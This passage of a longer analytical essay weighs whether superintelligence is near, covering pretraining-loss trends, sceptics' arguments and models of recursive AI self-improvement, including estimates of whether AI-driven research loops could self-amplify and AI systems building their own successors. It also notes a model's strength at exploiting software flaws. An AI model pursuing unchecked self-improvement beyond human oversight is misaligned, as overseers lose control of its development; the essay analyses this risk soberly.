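Two days after Pachocki's post, METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the losses plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

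Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of line. At the newer rate, a developer whose model has a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, in less than five months. At the older rate, it would take about two years and nine months.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI scaling, suspects the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi, who reports this doubt, thinks Ord is probably wrong but could be right, and says OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text. A small sample of one company's code could favour recent models for reasons largely unrelated to general ability, for example if they trained on much more code of a similar style. Testing the same models on a larger and more varied set of texts would show whether the bend remains.

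Others accept the bend but dispute its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it fits what people already knew about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that, within a few months, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up and used its idle computing power. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks this should be the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

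Reports from the time support the first part of this account. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected reports that large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Information had reported that OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4 improved on it far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI. The article attributed this to a shortage of processors and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve a model. It predicted that scaling would pause rather than end, a forecast that has held up well.

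Pachocki also attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation of the research. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. It could keep falling quickly if AI systems are contributing more and more to the design of their successors, and Pachocki thinks a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining is possible as soon as 2027. Nine months of data are too few to show which explanation is right.

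The scaling law may have held throughout. It relates loss to compute, but the published chart plots loss against dates, and a company's compute use in a given year depends on its budget, its supply of processors and its other plans. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would let outsiders check whether OpenAI's models followed one curve all along or moved to a better one in 2026. OpenAI's staff presumably know already, so they can forecast the next model's loss better than anyone outside. Pachocki has this information too, but he still can't say what will appear below 0.70.

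### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasters can also extend a trend in abilities directly, without predicting the loss. The UK AI Security Institute does this for hacking, using time horizons like METR's. It first estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. Newer models then exceeded the revised trend too.

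Claude Mythos Preview was one model that drew attention to this kind of ability. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and at first withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained the model to have these skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is accurate, nobody could have learned of the ability from a list of Anthropic's training goals.

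The word "explicitly" still allows for indirect training, though. Anthropic had trained its models heavily on programming, which normally includes finding faults in code. An informed observer could have expected hacking to improve along with coding, even without knowing by how much. Outsiders also can't check the statement against the training data. The statement is therefore good evidence that training for one purpose can produce a related, dangerous skill, but weaker evidence that such skills come as a complete surprise.

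How surprising Mythos Preview was also depends on the measure. Its result on METR's time horizon alarmed many people in May. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers a broader range of tests. He added that METR's tasks are all software tasks, and that a model needs to complete them only half the time. He was right about the difference between the two measures. But someone responsible for securing a computer network needs to know how fast one particular ability is growing, and an average that stays on trend doesn't measure that.

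Experts have underestimated other results of the past year. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, who predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14 per cent. A model scored 33 per cent. One question on one benchmark isn't enough to conclude that the panel is generally too cautious, and such scores also depend on the software used to run the model and on how much computing power it may use.

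Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research have also been too low. METR investigated this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with unusual access to the company, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one either. METR's estimate has an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, so its low end is consistent with the top of Greenblatt's range.

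Estimates of how fast METR's time horizon is growing have also been revised. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* estimates that it has recently doubled about every three and a half months, or grown about tenfold a year. The older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. One likely cause is that developers began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models reason at length before answering, which scaling laws for pretraining don't cover. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration to the period when these changes began.

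Epoch AI found this acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training for such restricted conditions. If so, the choice of training tasks partly determines which trends change, and someone who doesn't know what a company is training for will have trouble predicting which ones will.

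These cases aren't a fair sample of forecasts, because people remember and publicise the large misses. The misses also include both overestimates and underestimates. In 2024, developers who had expected another leap from bigger training runs were disappointed, and the people who then concluded that scaling was over were wrong about 2026.

### What remains of the fourth premise

The fourth premise is that the chatbots of the next few years will still lack whatever superintelligence requires. Repeated low scores by successive models on some ability are weak evidence for this, because a model can halve its errors while its score stays close to zero, as the 30-step example shows. In March 2026 the best models made almost no progress in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but within six months this proved not to be a lasting limit.

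A better defence would identify something that more training of the same kind can't supply. Lasting memory is a reasonable candidate, because a model whose weights stay fixed during use won't start learning from experience just because its loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. But developers could change the design, and the premise also rules out new methods. A scaling law can't predict when someone will find a method that works. The defender would have to explain why several well-funded companies, which all know about the problem and already have partial remedies, will fail to solve it in that time.

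Optimists have no more evidence that models with a loss below 0.70 will have lasting memory, or sound judgement about their own work, than sceptics have that they won't. Pachocki expects important new abilities in that range, and he has seen unexpected ones appear at higher losses, but he doesn't say that the new abilities will be the ones that current models lack.

The fourth premise could be true, but at present nobody can derive it from what developers know. Their most reliable forecast is of a model's average error on a sample of text, and the chief scientist of the company that published it says he doesn't know which abilities the next improvement will bring. Anyone confident that the missing abilities will stay missing must have another reason, such as a theory of what networks of this kind can never learn.

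## What follows for claims that superintelligence is near

Even if someone finds such a theory and all four premises of the known-limits argument are true, it follows only that the chatbots of the next few years won't be superintelligent. Researchers might still build a different kind of system in that time, possibly with help from chatbots, and the argument needs a fifth premise to rule that out.

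Sceptics have offered several candidates. The most influential is about how slowly people take up new technology.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They mean the comparison as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

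Their prediction relies on the gap between inventing a method and changing how people live. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan treats the language model as an invention and an AI code editor as a product built on it. Diffusion comes afterwards, as people try the product and slowly rearrange their work around it. O'Reilly quotes an example Narayanan gave in 2025 of most people keeping their old habits when better models were available. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of its paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day.

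Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't depend on chatbots being narrow. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, and questions calling that normal. A reader can therefore accept the forecast while rejecting the first premise of the known-limits argument.

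Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect AI's effects on hospitals, courts and factories to take a long time, but a weaker reason to think that nobody will build a superintelligent system, because the companies that would build it adopt their own tools quickly. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 or 2026 had agents writing entire files. Narayanan, however, told O'Reilly that if AI did begin to improve itself, he wouldn't expect that to be an exception to the usual pattern. Studies of diffusion in other industries can't settle whether he is right, because that depends on how AI research works.

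### Doubts about language models

Other sceptics, including LeCun, think models built on text are the wrong kind of machine. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) argues that invented facts, unreliable reasoning and unpredictable errors are inherent to language models. He had listed seven such weaknesses in December 2022, before GPT-4 came out, and he found them in every major model of the next three years. He argues that improving the technology won't necessarily lead to superintelligence.

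Marcus's evidence fits the models of 2025 better than today's. For instance, he wrote that models still couldn't work reliably with external tools, but the agents of 2026 use tools to break into well-defended software. Still, when a weakness persists through several generations of models, that is a reason to suspect that more of the same training won't remove it.

His essay supports the third and fourth premises, at least for human-level intelligence, but conflicts with the second. One of his seven predictions was that GPT-4 would make stupid errors that were hard to anticipate. He is confident that language models have limits, and he also thinks nobody can predict where a given model will fail. These views are compatible, but someone who holds both can't base the first on the developers' tests.

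The word "alone" also matters. Marcus thinks language models may be part of the eventual solution, alongside systems with more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning. He notes that chatbots already use calculators and run their own code. If developers keep adding such parts, the product may acquire what it lacks, and people may still call it a chatbot. The fourth premise would then be false, even though Marcus was right about language models.

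Neither Marcus nor LeCun thinks that human-level machines are impossible. Marcus says outright that AGI is achievable, and LeCun is working on an alternative design. So their case against language models isn't enough to predict when such machines will arrive. They would also have to estimate how long the alternative will take to develop, and how much present chatbots will speed up that work.

### Slow experiments and scarce feedback

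A third group of sceptics would expect obstacles even if the machines were extremely intelligent. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that intelligence is rarely the only thing in short supply. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for about 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while about 80 per cent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium.

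Mukunda adds that intelligence needs feedback. AI has done best in programming, mathematics and weather forecasting, where data is plentiful and clear answers come quickly. A cancer researcher has to wait years to see how a living body responds. A cleverer researcher may choose better experiments but can't make the body respond faster. Progress also gets harder as people solve the easy problems. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to a study he cites by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others.

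Engineers describe one version of this problem with Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose that AI makes 80 per cent of a research project ten times faster. The whole project then goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, the project could never go more than five times faster, because people would still have to do the remaining fifth. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has happened inside Anthropic, where people's capacity to review code now limits how much of Claude's output the company can use.

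Much of this argument concerns what a superintelligent system could achieve in the world, and how soon. A system could be superintelligent without having cured a disease or built a power station. But if some expertise, such as judging which drug is worth a trial, can only come from slow experience, the argument also bears on whether such a system is near. AI research gives faster feedback than medicine, however. Much of it is programming, and a researcher who changes a training method can often see within hours or days whether a small model has improved.

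Jerry Kaplan makes a more sweeping claim in his Persuasion essay. He accepts that AI systems could improve themselves step by step, but says that virtually every such process reaches a point where no further improvement is possible. His example is a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page. A programmer can cut that to one second and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make the browser fetch a page before the user asks. He is right that there is a limit, but the browser in his example becomes a hundred times faster before reaching it. His argument counts against superintelligence only if the limit for AI lies near human ability, which he doesn't try to show.

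### Reaching superintelligence through AI research

A 2026 essay in Prospect dismisses AGI as an arbitrary collection of abilities that happen to be measurable and commercially useful. It argues that the real successes of AI come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2. This argument is meant to deflate talk of superintelligence, but it also suggests that, even if the essay is right about AGI, superintelligence might arrive through a system that does AI research very well.

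The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. A narrower machine could start the same process. Even if superintelligence requires lasting memory, the system that invents it doesn't need to have it, just as the engineers who designed the first aircraft couldn't fly. So the third premise can be true of the finished system even if the process of building it starts with today's chatbots.

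In his September essay, Newport calls this idea a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. That is a fair complaint about anyone who asserts that machines will take over the work without explaining how. The details matter because they determine whether a loop in which better AI leads to better research dies out or keeps growing.

A simple series illustrates the difference. Suppose that researchers make one unit of progress by their own efforts. The better AI they now have brings k further units, those bring k × k more, and so on. The total, S, is

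S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Everything after the first 1 is k times the whole series, so S = 1 + kS, and therefore

S = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. The total is 2 units at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 20 at k = 0.95. At k = 1 it has no limit.

When k is close to 1, a small error in k greatly changes the total, so a rough measurement is little help in predicting it. At k = 0.9, the total is ten units, and making nine of them takes about 22 rounds, which is more than five years if each round takes three months. At k = 1, every round adds one more unit, so progress continues at a constant rate. Progress speeds up only if k is above 1, and k may not stay above 1.

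Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out a quantity much like k, which resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of this that survives review, testing and the other steps on the way to the next model. σ is how much harder each gain makes the next one. Gains grow from one generation of models to the next if R is above 1, and fade if it is below. As an invented example, suppose a gain could make research 10 per cent more productive, but half of this is lost because people can't review the output quickly enough. If further progress also becomes 8 per cent harder, R is (0.10 × 0.5)/0.08, or about 0.6. If the company then reorganises its reviewing so that nine tenths of the benefit gets through, R rises to about 1.1 without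 any improvement in the model.

In Burtsev's model, a loop can thus become self-amplifying without reaching any particular level of intelligence, and before anyone notices an acceleration. Rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop has become self-amplifying, since a company can go faster by buying more processors or hiring more people. Even when R is above 1, the speed of improvement is limited because each further gain comes only with the next model. If R were 1.5 and a new model took six months, a small gain would take at least ten months to double.

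*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that a feedback loop doesn't imply runaway growth. Better scores on general tasks may not help with whatever is holding research back, and more research may not produce better systems. So the possibility of a loop weakens the known-limits argument, but we need measurements to know by how much.

### How strong the loop is now

The most careful attempt to compare these quantities with real data comes from a group of economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and processors stayed the same. Their condition can be written as

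return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Efficiency means how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability, and each unit is an improvement by a factor of about 2.7. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. They put the last term, the number of index points gained per unit of efficiency, at 6.5. Each further index point must then make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive.

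To estimate the actual gain, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. A gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. Since this is below the 15 per cent needed, the group concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. In terms of the series, k would be a little under 0.6, and each unit of progress from other sources would produce between 2 and 2.5 units in total.

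Changing one input could reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency across all of model development grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing that figure alone lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the average gain of 9 per cent a point is enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent.

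Other corrections go the opposite way. The group thinks the engineers very likely overstated their gain. It also notes OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If companies are putting in far more effort than the calculation assumes, they are getting less progress per unit of effort, and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. The calculation shows what to measure, but nobody outside the companies has good enough data to say confidently whether they are above or below the threshold.

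According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes close collaboration with people, but none was at AL5.

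Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators much the same access to its systems as its own staff have. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

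Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic judged its research to be significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in an earlier period. The two estimates are compatible, because METR compared periods that differed in staff and computing power as well as in help from AI. Neither estimate shows that k is above 1.

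Surveys of staff are a weak basis for such estimates. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions of this kind. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all the work. That criticism applies to anyone reassured that none of the work is at AL5.

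AI agents have done less well in independent tests of their ability to do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but each project's original authors rejected the resulting papers. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they are consistent with Mollick's experience with Claude Fable 5.2's overlong research paper.

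AI models may be getting better at choosing what to try, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. These figures also come from the developer, and picking the better next step is easier than planning a whole project.

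Google has since made a similar claim without figures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times in November that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models, and that people would keep oversight of the process (reported in Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He has a commercial reason to say this, but his statement is still evidence that AI is helping with AI research at more than one company. It doesn't help to estimate k.

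### Why a strong loop might still stall

Even if k rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which could produce a spurt followed by a slowdown. Suppose a training run has two necessary stages, each costing $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. After that, further improvements to the cheaper stage can save at most $0.5 million, and progress depends on the stage that AI can't yet improve.

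A shortage of processors could be one such obstacle. The group cites an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its products, and that most of the rest went on experiments. A thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same processors. Companies can buy more, but they need money, electricity and permission to build data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

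The gains may also stay narrow. AI systems improve most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, so a loop might produce systems that are extraordinary at programming and mathematics but still handle a difficult customer badly. Such systems would not be superintelligent. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a narrow system might discover methods that let models learn from far fewer examples and update their weights while in use. Chatbots now lack this kind of lasting learning, and a system that had it could become much broader.

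### What ignorance can't show

The evidence on released and future models gave good reason to doubt that developers know their systems' limits. That doubt is a reason to be less sure that superintelligence isn't coming soon, but some people wrongly take it as a reason to expect superintelligence soon.

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2030 a 20 per cent chance before looking at any test results, then lowers this to 5 per cent because the developers' tests seem to show firm limits. If she learns that the tests can't establish such limits, she should go back towards 20 per cent, but she has no reason to go to 80 per cent.

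To raise her estimate above 20 per cent, she would need an observation that is more likely if superintelligence is near than if it isn't. Surprise at what models can do is weak evidence, because people have been surprised at every stage. OpenAI knew less about GPT-3 in 2020 than it now knows about Astra, and six years later there was still no superintelligence. A reliable measurement of k, or a model that learned a new profession on the job, would be much better evidence.

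The same caution applies to alarm from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Prospect essay criticises reporters for assuming that the people making the technology must know best. Employees do see unreleased models and know how fast the research is going, so their fears deserve some weight. But Pachocki's uncertainty about the next models suggests that insiders are also judging without important facts.

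Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is coming, but they don't think anyone should rely on their being right. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call for governments to make reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal" and to prepare for catastrophes through resilience. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. One can accept that this advice fits the evidence better than confidence that AI's limits are known, even if one disagrees about the measures.

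### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts that seem to disagree by decades are about different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a 2025 pilot study in which METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) whether effective compute, which combines computing power with efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029.

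Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, modelled what would happen if AI research were already fully automated. Mukunda reports their estimate of the chance that three years' worth of progress would then happen in one year.

The latest of the dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition of AGI is demanding. The system must do better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

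| Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2026 | AI can build its own successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Experts in METR's pilot, 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot, 2025 | The same | 8% by 2029 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Three years of progress in one, given fully automatic AI research | About 60%, no date |
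| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, on its demanding definition | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

None of these is a forecast of superintelligence. The 2050 estimate is also easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. The experts' median probability of that was 80 per cent, which implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent that AGI arrives by 2050.

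Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Marcus recalls Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which few people would say came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts underestimated AI's progress in competitive programming.

Clark and the Institute's experts could both be right. A system might be good enough at AI research in 2028 to build its successor, and later systems built through the same process might still do worse than the best lawyers or teachers twenty years later. That would require the loop to fade or its gains to stay within AI research and similar fields. Someone who accepts Clark's date and expects k to stay above 1, with gains that spread to other kinds of work, should expect AGI long before 2050.
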